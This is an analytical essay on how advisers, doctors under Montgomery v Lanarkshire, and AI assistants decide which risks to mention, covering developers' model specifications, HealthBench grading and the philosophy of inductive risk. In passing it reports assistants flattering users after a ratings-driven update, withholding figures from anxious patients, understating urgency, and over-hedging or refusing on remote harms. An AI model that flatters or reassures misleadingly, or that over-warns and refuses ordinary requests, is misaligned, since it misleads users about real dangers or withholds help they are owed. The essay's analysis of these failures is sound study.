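When an assistant moves a client from 4% to 22% in stocks, it may be correcting a mistake, if the client ticked the wrong box, or overruling a real wish to take no risk. If the client with $37,000 had refused all risk, the change would raise their stock holdings from about $1,500 to $8,100, and a 30% fall in the market would cost them about $2,400 instead of $440. A single answer isn't enough to tell which kind of client the assistant is advising.

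The distinction between tolerance and capacity settles some of these cases. An adviser can work out much of a client's capacity from their income, savings and plans, and can refuse to recommend more risk than the client could bear, however willing the client is. Ignoring a client's caution is harder to justify, even when their capacity is large, because the FCA's rules require a recommendation to match their tolerance as well. Bakshi and colleagues similarly argue that willingness to take risk is for the client to state, while age, income and wealth affect their capacity to take it.

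A client's cautious answer about risk can rest on a misunderstanding. ESMA gives the example of a client with a prudent attitude to risk but ambitious investment goals, and tells firms to contact such clients to resolve the contradiction. An assistant could do the same by showing what a portfolio without stocks would probably be worth at retirement, then asking whether the client still wants it. If they do, the assistant has a much better reason to respect the answer.

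Repeated questions can also put pressure on a client, particularly if the firm earns more from riskier products. ESMA warns firms against inducing clients to update their profiles so that an unsuitable investment appears suitable. It suggests checking for profiles that changed too often or just days before a recommendation. An assistant that asks again only when the client sounds cautious would create the same problem, even if nobody profited.

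A user-set threshold therefore needs some way to catch mistakes. If an assistant saved one answer about risk and applied it to every later question, a careless choice could affect the user's advice for years. The wording of the question also matters. The client with $37,000 said they would take "average financial risks", which leaves the assistant to decide what is average. A client answering ESMA's question about acceptable losses might say "no more than $5,000 in a year", which an assistant can compare with a particular fund's possible losses. Bakshi and colleagues did not test whether people answer that kind of question more consistently.

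## Montgomery v Lanarkshire and the risks a patient must be told about

Financial advisers in the UK must ask about a client's attitude to risk before recommending an investment. Doctors must instead tell patients about certain risks so that patients can apply their own attitudes. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), about an obstetrician who considered a danger too small to mention.

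### What the obstetrician left out

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby at a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which often leads to large babies with broad shoulders. The main danger in such births is shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders get stuck in the mother's pelvis. Staff can resolve about 70% of cases by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. In other cases they may have to push the head back in for an emergency caesarean, or cut through a joint in the pelvis.

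Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her none of this. The table uses the judgment's figures to estimate what would happen if 10,000 women with diabetes went into labour.

| Outcome | Chance given in the judgment | Expected number in 10,000 labours |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia | 9–10% | 900–1,000 |
| Heavy bleeding after the birth | 11% of dystocia cases | 100–110 |
| Most severe grade of tear | 3.8% of dystocia cases | 34–38 |
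| Nerve injury to the baby's arm | about 0.2% of dystocia cases | about 2 |
| Trapped cord causing cerebral palsy or death | under 0.1% of dystocia cases | fewer than 1 |

The estimate for nerve injuries may be too low. A later passage of the judgment gives the chance as about 1 in 500 without limiting it to cases of shoulder dystocia, which would mean 20 injuries instead of 2.

McLellan accepted that 9–10% was a high risk of shoulder dystocia. She didn't mention it because she thought the risk of a grave problem for the baby was very small. She also expected most women who heard about it to ask for a caesarean, and she believed "it's not in the maternal interests for women to have caesarean sections". So she knew that her patients' threshold for choosing a caesarean was lower than hers, and by not telling them about the risk she applied her own threshold instead of theirs.

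McLellan's view had some justification. On the table's figures, 10,000 caesareans would prevent only two or three injuries to babies, and some nerve injuries heal. But they would also spare 900 to 1,000 women an emergency that can frighten and injure them. McLellan's "very small" described only the risk of the worst outcomes for the baby.

McLellan also had an explicit threshold, which she did not tell Montgomery about. She normally offered a caesarean to women with diabetes if she expected the baby to weigh at least 4.5 kg, but lowered this to 4 kg for Montgomery because of her height. She estimated the baby would weigh 3.9 kg at 38 weeks. But she had planned the birth for five days after that, and she later accepted that an estimate for the planned day would have been above 4 kg. She also ignored the scan's 10% margin of error, because allowing for it would have meant caesareans for "virtually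 all diabetics".

Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan testified that she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically, and would have performed a caesarean on request. McLellan had told Montgomery that she would be able to deliver vaginally and could have a caesarean if difficulties arose. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he lost some or all of his oxygen supply for 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm, and a planned caesarean would have prevented both.

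### Three standards for what to disclose

The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim because they applied a professional standard. Under this standard, doctors need to disclose only what a responsible body of doctors would disclose, even if other doctors would say more. Two medical experts defended McLellan's approach, which was enough to meet the standard.

Under a second standard, a doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. Under a third, the doctor must disclose those that this particular patient would probably find significant, as far as the doctor knows or ought to know. The third can matter in cases like Australia's *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), where the patient faced a risk of blindness in one eye and was already blind in the other, so the risk meant far more to her than to most people.

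The UK Supreme Court replaced the professional standard with a combination of the other two. A risk is "material" if it meets either standard. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of both a recommended treatment and any reasonable alternatives.

The judges reasoned that medical training equips doctors to say what the risks of a treatment are, but not to decide which of them a patient should be willing to take. For much the same reason, Europe's food-safety advisers keep estimates of a risk separate from judgements about whether it is acceptable. Lady Hale, one of the judges, added that McLellan's opinion of caesareans looked like a judgement that vaginal birth was "in some way morally preferable", rather than a purely medical one.

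This legal test sets a threshold for mentioning a risk, which is lower than the threshold for acting on it. A patient can hear about a material risk and accept it, as a woman might if she greatly values a natural birth. Doctors can still recommend the option they prefer, provided they explain why and make sure the patient knows the arguments on each side.

### Why the Court refused to set a percentage

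The UK Supreme Court held that a risk's percentage alone does not determine whether it is material. If doctors had to disclose every risk above 1% and no others, they would have to mention a 2% chance of a bruise but could omit a 0.5% chance of blindness. Materiality also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefits of the treatment, and what the alternatives and their risks are. The threshold rule uses these same quantities.

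An earlier case, *Wyatt v Curtis* (2003), concerned a roughly 1% chance that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause significant brain damage to the baby. One of the judges observed that a doctor might well consider that chance insubstantial, while the mother might see a new danger that doubled the background risk of a catastrophe.

The alternative, a planned caesarean, made a large difference for Montgomery. The Court described its risk as "extremely small" for the mother and "virtually non-existent" for the baby. It gave no figures for either, so readers have to trust the judges' descriptions.

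Doctors needn't discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that they don't want to, or with an unconscious patient who needs emergency treatment. They may also withhold information if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but the Court warned that they must not use this exception to prevent a choice they consider unwise. McLellan couldn't rely on it because she kept quiet on the grounds that women would choose caesareans if told.

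### Hindsight, over-warning and time

People who have suffered a rare harm may sincerely but wrongly believe that they would have heeded a warning. The trial judge doubted Montgomery's evidence partly for this reason. The UK Supreme Court relied instead on McLellan, who had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean. Few patients will have such helpful evidence from their own doctor. Doctors have some protection, because a later case confirmed that they needn't warn of risks they could not reasonably have known about. But judges still decide after the harm has happened whether the risk was significant, and the Court accepted that its test would make the outcome of lawsuits less predictable.

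Another worry is that doctors will protect themselves by warning about everything. The Court replied that "bombarding" patients with technical information doesn't fulfil the duty, and neither does routinely asking for a signature. It also suggested that patients who had knowingly accepted a risk might be less likely to sue. However, *Medical consent; striking the right balance between shared decision-making and shared responsibility* reports that payouts for failure to inform have risen sharply since the judgment. The rise doesn't prove that doctors now warn too much, since some payouts may be for failures that the old standard would have excused.

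Doctors also have little time for these discussions. The Court pointed out that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, had long required something similar, and that a legal duty would force hurried doctors to pause. This supports having the duty but doesn't give doctors more time. *The conundrums of the reasonable patient standard in English medical law* argues that the test unfairly exposes doctors to arbitrary legal risks, although the paper mistakes the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia for the chance of serious injury to the baby. Arvind and McMahon, in *Responsiveness and the Role of Rights in Medical Law*, argue that the judgment's effects differ significantly from the goals of the Council guidance the judges drew on.

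Australia also uses a patient-centred test, but American states are divided. According to *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, some require physicians to disclose what a reasonable patient would expect to know, and others what a reasonable physician would disclose.

### McCulloch and the list of options

The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited the duty. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pains in 2012. His cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, and told her he had no pain when she saw him. He died the day after he went home. His family argued that she should at least have told him the drugs were an option.

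The Court disagreed. It held that the professional standard still governs which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor rules out six, the doctor need not mention those six as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision. This holds even if the doctor knows that other responsible doctors would offer them. The doctor must tell the patient about the remaining four and their material risks.

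The family's lawyers objected that a doctor's view of which treatments are suitable can contain a value judgement, and that this approach "hollows out" the patient's right to choose. The judges replied that a different rule would make doctors describe treatments they considered inappropriate, and might lead them to list every possible option to protect themselves.

Patients gain little from hearing about treatments that would be dangerous for them. But a doctor may also reject a treatment because its benefit seems too small to be worth the side effects, and then the patient never learns that there was a choice. Montgomery would have won under this rule too, because no responsible body of doctors denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative.

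### How far the reasoning reaches an assistant

No court has settled whether an AI assistant's developer owes users a duty like this. Wong, in an article for *Counsel* magazine, calls it an open question in English law whether chatbot providers owe a duty of care for negligent misstatements, and argues that they probably do. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, an expert group's statement that doesn't bind the courts, covers AI more generally. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *AI and liability* (2026), the group concluded that an AI system cannot itself be liable but that ordinary negligence law can apply to the people and companies behind it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the group also concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they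 couldn't foresee.

Even a duty to avoid negligent misstatements would be narrower than a doctor's duty. McLellan's description of the risk to the baby was roughly accurate, but she left out information she had a duty to give. An assistant that accurately calls a serious injury "very unlikely" could leave out just as much.

A lawsuit against OpenAI concerns reassurance more directly. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that ChatGPT told a user with dizzy spells to take it easy and said he would recover with time. OpenAI replied that its terms of service rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care.

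Little legal or ethical writing from 2025 or 2026 applies the idea of a material risk to an AI assistant's own advice. More of it concerns doctors' use of AI in patient care. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery*, for example, applies the Montgomery test to what surgeons should tell families about the AI tools they use.

In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose that patients talk to a doctor first, then discuss the treatment with a language model for as long as they like. The model would help them work out what their values imply for the decision. It would also send the doctor a report of their questions and any apparent misunderstandings, which the doctor would discuss with them before taking consent. This would ease the problem of limited time, and it might help patients who don't want to bother a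 doctor with "trivial queries". But the proposal is untested, and it relies on a doctor to catch mistakes, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT at home whether to worry may never speak to a doctor.

The Court's main argument does not depend on the adviser being a doctor. A doctor or an assistant can know how often a harm occurs without knowing how much a particular person would mind it. The reasonable-patient standard is also fairly easy to apply to an assistant, which can mention the risks most people in the user's position would want to know about.

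The particular-patient standard is harder, because it depends on what the adviser knows or ought to know. A doctor has medical records and can examine the patient, while an assistant may have only one sentence to go on. It would not know a user was already blind in one eye unless the user said so. But it can ask, and asking takes it much less time than it would take a doctor. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has less excuse for missing such facts.

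The UK Supreme Court also rejected the idea that doctors need to explain risks only when patients ask the right question. Patients who know least about a danger are the least able to ask about it, and may express only a general worry, as Montgomery did. The chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested gave numbers less often when the patient sounded anxious, which is nearly the opposite of what this reasoning would require. The exception for disclosures that would seriously harm a patient's health would probably not excuse this, since ordinary worry is not such a harm and an assistant is poorly placed to judge who would be harmed.

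*McCulloch* is harder to apply to AI assistants. Judges can compare a doctor's list of options with what responsible colleagues would have offered, but assistants have no profession of their own to provide that comparison. Their developers' policies are a weaker substitute because each company writes its own.

Suppose a pregnant woman with diabetes tells an assistant that she is worried about the size of her baby. If it replied only that serious injuries to babies are very rare, that would be true, but it would repeat McLellan's omission. To meet the Court's standard, it would also have to tell her about the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, what that could involve for her, and the alternative of a caesarean with its own risks. She could then raise the subject with her obstetrician, even if the assistant knew too little about her to recommend either kind of birth.

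## What developers tell their assistants about warnings

Developers write instructions for their AI assistants, but no profession sets standards for them. OpenAI publishes its instructions as the Model Spec, Anthropic publishes a constitution for its assistant, Claude, and both companies train their models to follow these documents. The rules and examples in both documents favour some risk thresholds over others, but neither document gives a probability below which an assistant can leave out a danger.

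### OpenAI's rules and who can change them

In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The table shows the instructions that matter most for warnings. "Business" here means a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models.

| Subject | What the assistant should do | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
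| Doubt about an answer | Express it when it would or should affect what the user does | The business or the user, even indirectly |
| Caveats | Avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers | The business or the user, even indirectly |
| Withheld facts | Don't deliberately omit what would materially change the user's understanding | The business or the user, but only explicitly |
| Medical, legal and financial questions | Give information, but not definitive advice that a licensed professional should give | The business, but not the user |
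| Imminent physical danger | Try to prevent it without being judgemental or prescriptive | Neither |

OpenAI has since updated the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false premises. OpenAI lists no change to the rules in the table.

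Users can ask for fewer caveats, or for a percentage where the assistant would normally write "I think". But a ChatGPT user who wants a plain verdict on a symptom can't turn off the rule about professional advice.

Answers that follow that rule can still imply a risk threshold. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing). The approved reply says this condition is the typical cause, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is "sudden, frequent, or severe". This implies that occasional mild dizziness doesn't need a doctor. The user has to decide whether losing their vision counts as severe.

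In one OpenAI example, an assistant watching through a camera sees someone walk away from food on a lit stove. OpenAI wants the assistant to stay silent until black smoke comes from the pan, and labels an earlier reminder a "premature warning". A reminder takes a few seconds and a kitchen fire can kill, so a single reminder could be worthwhile even if the chance of fire were tiny. OpenAI's choice makes more sense if people who hear a warning every time they leave the stove would soon ignore the warnings.

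The other example is a strong smell of gas in a kitchen. In the approved reply, the assistant tells the user "you might consider leaving the area immediately" and adds that it isn't a trained professional. OpenAI has a reason to avoid detailed instructions, because the rejected reply includes an instruction to unplug the stove, which could cause a spark. But the user should leave at once, and the assistant's doubt about its own expertise has weakened that advice to "might consider".

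OpenAI mostly lets users decide about risks to themselves, except for self-harm. If a plan seems to conflict with someone's long-term goals, the assistant should mention this briefly and then respect their decision. OpenAI is stricter about risks to other people. For example, no business or user can unlock detailed instructions for making a biological weapon.

OpenAI says the assistant should generally assume the preferences of an "average, reasonable human being" when users don't state their own. This resembles the reasonable-patient standard in *Montgomery*. OpenAI also allows for differences between users by telling the assistant to ask a question when a wrong assumption would be worse than the inconvenience of asking.

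### How much doubt calls for a hedge

OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking isn't enough to decide when to hedge, because it doesn't include how much better each outcome is than the next.

Let *r* be the chance that an answer is right. Suppose a hedge makes a right answer less useful by an amount *g* and a wrong answer less harmful by an amount *h*. If the assistant has to choose between a plain answer and a hedged one, it should hedge when

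(1 − *r*) × *h* > *r* × *g*, or equivalently *r* < *h*/(*g* + *h*).

If *g* and *h* are equal, the assistant should hedge whenever it is less than 50% sure. If a confident mistake is harmful enough to make *h* nine times *g*, that threshold rises to 90%. Both policies fit OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI calls for more explicit hedging when a mistake could do serious harm, but leaves the degree up to the model.

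This calculation concerns doubt about the answer, not the size of a danger. OpenAI's default rule against giving percentages also applies only to the assistant's own doubt, so the assistant may give approximate figures or ranges for other quantities. A model could still apply the rule too broadly and leave out the chance of a side effect, but this is a guess about training, and OpenAI has not reported it.

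### Anthropic's preference for judgement

Anthropic describes its constitution as "a crucial part of our model training process". The version published in January 2026 relies more on Claude's judgement than on ranked rules. Anthropic wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to give frank advice that fits the person's situation rather than defensive caution. It lists unnecessary warnings, and refusals based on very unlikely harms, among the faults to avoid. OpenAI's rule against definitive professional advice encourages more caution.

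If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their freedom to choose. When it weighs harms more broadly, it should consider how likely, severe, reversible and widespread they would be. Businesses can adjust many of Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust some within the limits the business sets.

Anthropic comes closest to giving a numerical threshold when it discusses harm to others. It suggests that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, would misuse the answer. Refusing at one in a million implies that one misuse is at least 999,999 times as bad as turning away one honest user. That ratio is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Anthropic gives no such figure for ordinary reassurance, such as telling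 someone that a headache can wait.

### How a threshold can enter unannounced

A developer can set a risk threshold without writing one down, for example through the text it uses to train a model. Both companies have confirmed that they train models on their published principles. It is reasonable to infer that an example about an unattended pan could also affect how readily a model warns people about headaches or suspicious emails.

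OpenAI has documented that users' reactions also influence how much its models flatter and caveat. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and later attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", which it described as a direct response to user feedback.

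Those reactions may also raise the threshold for warning people, though this is a plausible inference rather than an established finding. Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 people that a 1-in-1,000 danger is nothing to worry about. Most will probably be pleased, and they can rate the reply immediately. On average, one person will come to harm, perhaps months later, and is unlikely to return and change their rating. Ratings therefore reflect the comfort of being reassured much better than the harm that may follow.

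Concern about liability may instead lead developers to favor more warnings. OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals of the Model Spec. A missed emergency can lead to a lawsuit, while a needless visit to the doctor costs the developer almost nothing. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore send too many people to the doctor. But OpenAI hasn't attributed its rule on professional advice to liability, and the rule could also protect users from mistakes that the assistant states confidently.

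### What HealthBench rewards

Developers also grade replies against written criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test published in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote criteria for the replies, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The AI model GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets. The score for a conversation is the points the reply earns divided by the most it could have earned.

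One set of conversations tests emergency referral. Physicians sorted these into emergencies, non-emergencies and cases where the urgency depends on further facts. Another set tests how models respond to uncertainty. Its questions involve doubt that more information could reduce, doubt that would remain anyway, or little doubt, so a model that hedges every answer should do badly on some of them.

A single grading criterion can reward or penalise reassurance, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user has chest pain that physicians consider an emergency. A reply gets 10 points for sending the user to hospital, 5 for explaining what to do while waiting and 5 for clear language, but loses 8 if it describes the pain as probably harmless. A reply that does everything right scores 20 out of 20, but adding "it's probably nothing serious" lowers the score to 12, or 60%. If the physicians had considered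 the pain a minor strain, they might have awarded points for the same phrase.

The physicians therefore influence the threshold twice, when they decide what counts as an emergency and when they choose the number of points. The scale also limits how much worse one error can be than another. Suppose reassurance earns 1 point when a symptom is harmless and loses 10 points when it is an emergency, the widest ratio that two criteria allow in whole points. If *p* is the chance of an emergency, a model that maximised its expected points would offer reassurance when

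(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 10, or equivalently *p* < 1/11.

That is a threshold of about 9%, and most people would go to hospital for a much smaller chance of a heart attack. Physicians can strengthen the penalty by writing several criteria that the same mistake would violate, so HealthBench as a whole doesn't have a 9% threshold. The calculation also assumes that a developer trains a model on these points, whereas OpenAI presented HealthBench as a way to measure models.

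### Whether the models follow the documents

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution Anthropic had at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 did worse on the rule about medical, legal and financial advice, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgemental refusals.

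The lower score on professional advice could mean either that GPT-4.1 was too sure or that it left out a warning, because the rule is to avoid definitive advice and to include a short disclaimer or referral. The models in the audit are also old now. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec.

Tests of triage and security advice have found that assistants sometimes warn too little and sometimes too much. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' test, an assistant suggested getting rid of a device that might have malware, which is hard to reconcile with any developer's wish to avoid needless alarm.

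Some of these failures don't break a specific rule. OpenAI asks its assistants to avoid definitive diagnoses and refer patients to professionals. ChatGPT Health did both when it told a patient with an asthma attack to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but that advice may still be dangerous. A test that checks only whether a reply contains a referral would miss this, because the problem is how urgent the referral is.

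OpenAI tells its models that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases an objective question. In Jackson and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-4o gave numbers less often to patients who sounded afraid. This is a clearer conflict, because although the rule would not require a number for everyone, it does not support that difference.

### Discretion that users can't see

Anthropic favours judgement because fixed rules, though predictable and easy to check, can't cover every situation. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. If Claude were trained to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might learn to protect itself instead of attending to them. The spyware case also supports the argument, because the usual advice could endanger a victim of abuse.

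The UK Supreme Court also refused to reduce material risk to a percentage, for much the same reason. But the Court publishes its reasoning, and a patient can challenge a doctor's judgement in court. A user normally sees only the assistant's reply, with no sign of which dangers it left out or how likely they were.

Publishing the rules only partly helps users predict an assistant's warnings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for "a clear public framework" for how AI systems should behave. A reader of the entire Model Spec could learn that ChatGPT should avoid "excessive" hedging and wait for "sufficient" signs of danger before interrupting. They still couldn't predict whether ChatGPT would mention a 1-in-1,000 risk, because that depends on how the model applies those words.

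Users know even less when a business adds its own instructions. Suppose a health insurer tells its assistant to recommend emergency care only when the need is obvious. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger would still apply, but the insurer could influence many borderline cases. The Model Spec forbids an assistant from quietly applying instructions if doing so misleads the user, unless the business has explicitly marked them confidential. The insurer's customers might therefore never learn that the company paying for their care helped set the threshold.

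The developer can also change the threshold between conversations. If ChatGPT included a caveat in an answer in February 2026 and left it out after the March update, the user couldn't tell whether the model's estimate of the danger had fallen or OpenAI had asked for fewer caveats.

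## Stating the threshold, letting the user set it, or leaving it out

An assistant's discretion over warnings would be less of a problem if users could see or control it. The assistant could state the threshold it applies, let users set their own, or give them the facts without judging whether the danger is negligible. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether experts can avoid making such judgments, and much of what they said applies to chatbots.

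### Can an expert just report the probability?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid judging how much a mistake would matter. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. Rudner would demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

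Suppose a user has started taking a daily tablet to prevent migraines, reads that it can injure the liver, and asks an assistant whether to worry. Among people who take the tablet for a year, 1 in 1,000 get a serious liver injury and are ill for several months. A blood test takes a morning and would catch the problem in time to prevent the illness. (The tablet and its figures are imaginary.) If the assistant replied "It won't harm your liver", the reply would be 99.9% likely to be true. That would be certain enough if the side effect were hiccups, but whether it is enough for a liver injury depends on how bad the illness would be and how much trouble the test is.

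Rudner expected critics to say that scientists should just report the probability. He replied that reporting a probability also means accepting the claim that the probability has that value. If the figure for the tablet came from a trial in which 3 of 3,000 people had a liver injury, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. Someone who tells the user "1 in 1,000" has decided that this estimate is good enough for the purpose.

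Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe for all purposes will mislead either the physician or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for those with less at stake.

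Jeffrey thought the scientist could either tell both people the probability and let them decide, or make a separate judgement for each use. For an assistant, that means either leaving out the verdict or fitting it to the user. His argument counts against telling everyone who takes the tablet that there is nothing to worry about, or telling them all to have the test.

He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of physics without attaching probabilities to them. He answered Rudner by saying that scientists needn't accept claims about probabilities either. This answer works fairly well for the tablet, because a user who follows the rule *p* × *L* > *c* needs only a best estimate of *p*, and an adviser can offer 1 in 1,000 without treating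 it as settled. But somebody still has to choose a method for estimating *p* from three cases.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that value judgements enter well before anyone has a probability to report. In one of her examples, a 1978 study, Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, the seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting every doubtful growth as cancer may lead to needlessly strict regulation, while counting none may expose the public to harm. The pathologists could not judge the slides blind, because livers from the higher doses also showed other damage.

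The researchers who tested the tablet could have faced the same choice. If the trial had produced four borderline cases as well as the three clear ones, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 counting only the clear cases and about 1 in 430 counting all seven. An assistant that gave only the first figure would be passing on the researchers' judgement about which mistake is worse.

Some verdicts are still better than others. Douglas held that values can affect how much evidence to demand but are never evidence themselves, so wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. A judgement by researchers also doesn't justify a further one by an assistant. The assistant could mention the borderline cases and leave the decision to the user, but it couldn't call that reply free of value judgements.

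Other philosophers have since defended Rudner's side. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that people who advise policy makers have to make such judgements for practical reasons. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to a critic that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. If they are right, an assistant can make fewer value judgements, or make them more visible, but can't avoid them entirely.

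### Three replies about the tablet

A reply that states its threshold could read:

> About 1 in 1,000 people who take this tablet for a year get a serious liver injury. A blood test would catch it early. I suggest the test when the risk is above 1 in 500, so I wouldn't suggest it here. That threshold treats the injury as 500 times as bad as losing a morning to the test. If you'd consider it more than 1,000 times as bad, the test makes sense for you.

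A reply that asks for the user's threshold could read:

> About 1 in 1,000 people who take this tablet for a year get a serious liver injury. A blood test that takes a morning would catch it early. How hard is it for you to take a morning off? And what would happen to your work and family if you were ill for several months? Once I know, I can suggest whether to have the test.

A reply that gives only the facts could read:

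> About 1 in 1,000 people who take this tablet for a year get a serious liver injury, which usually means several months of illness. A blood test takes a morning and would catch the problem early enough to prevent the illness.

Stating the threshold of 1 in 500 lets the user check what it assumes, which would be impossible if the assistant said only "the risk is negligible." If a morning is four hours, 500 mornings are 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, so the assistant is treating several months of illness as a loss of less than three months. For a 1-in-1,000 risk, the break-even point is 1,000 mornings, or about 167 days. Someone who expected to be ill for six months, and counted every day of it as lost, should therefore have the test.

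### Putting numbers beside the words

Rudner's remedy supports stating the threshold. He thought scientists should be precise about their value judgements, because they can't control the ones they make unconsciously. If an assistant states its threshold, the user can disagree with it, and outsiders can test whether the assistant applies it.

Such a test is possible. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people fly a drone, sort emergency patients and invest in simulated tasks. Each first rated the danger of the situation and then chose what to do, so the researchers could compare how boldly they acted at the same level of perceived danger. Five of the six models kept almost the same order, from cautious to bold, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest at flying the drone and the most cautious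 in the other two. How sharply the models' choices changed as the danger rose depended more on the task. So a developer could describe a model as fairly cautious overall, but would need to measure its threshold separately for each kind of question before quoting a number. That number might also depend on the answer's format, as it did in the triage tests.

The closest evidence on whether readers would understand a stated threshold comes from research on the IPCC's climate reports, which define words such as "unlikely" as ranges of probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at an American university what probability each of 13 sentences from the reports was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's definitions, and the rest saw a range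 of numbers beside each word. The table compares the median answers with and without numbers in the sentence.

| Phrase | IPCC definition | Without numbers | With numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |

Putting numbers beside the words reduced the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The numbers made the most difference for "very unlikely", though the typical reader still took it to mean a probability well above its official range.

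In 2014, a much larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, collected answers in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered it for the news site SciDev.Net, 27% of people understood the phrases as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when the numbers appeared beside the phrases. Budescu told them that some participants may have let their own views about the climate affect their answers. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no reason to change the format, because none of the policy makers from 195 countries at a recent launch had seriously objected to it. The lack of serious objections isn't strong evidence that they understood the phrases, since people who misread a word don't usually notice.

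Changing the definitions may help as much as adding numbers. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a set of cutoffs based on how Americans ordinarily use the four phrases. Answers from Australian and British participants matched those cutoffs about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ones. An assistant could also choose words according to how its readers use them. This wouldn't help much with the tablet, because a typical reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33% has no everyday phrase left for 1 in 1,000.

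Probability words may be unnecessary when a forecast gives a numerical range. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) showed 1,202 people an intelligence forecast that used NATO's definitions. Among those who had seen the full definitions, 40% gave an estimate in the intended range when the forecast contained only a word, and 69% did when it contained a range, with or without the word.

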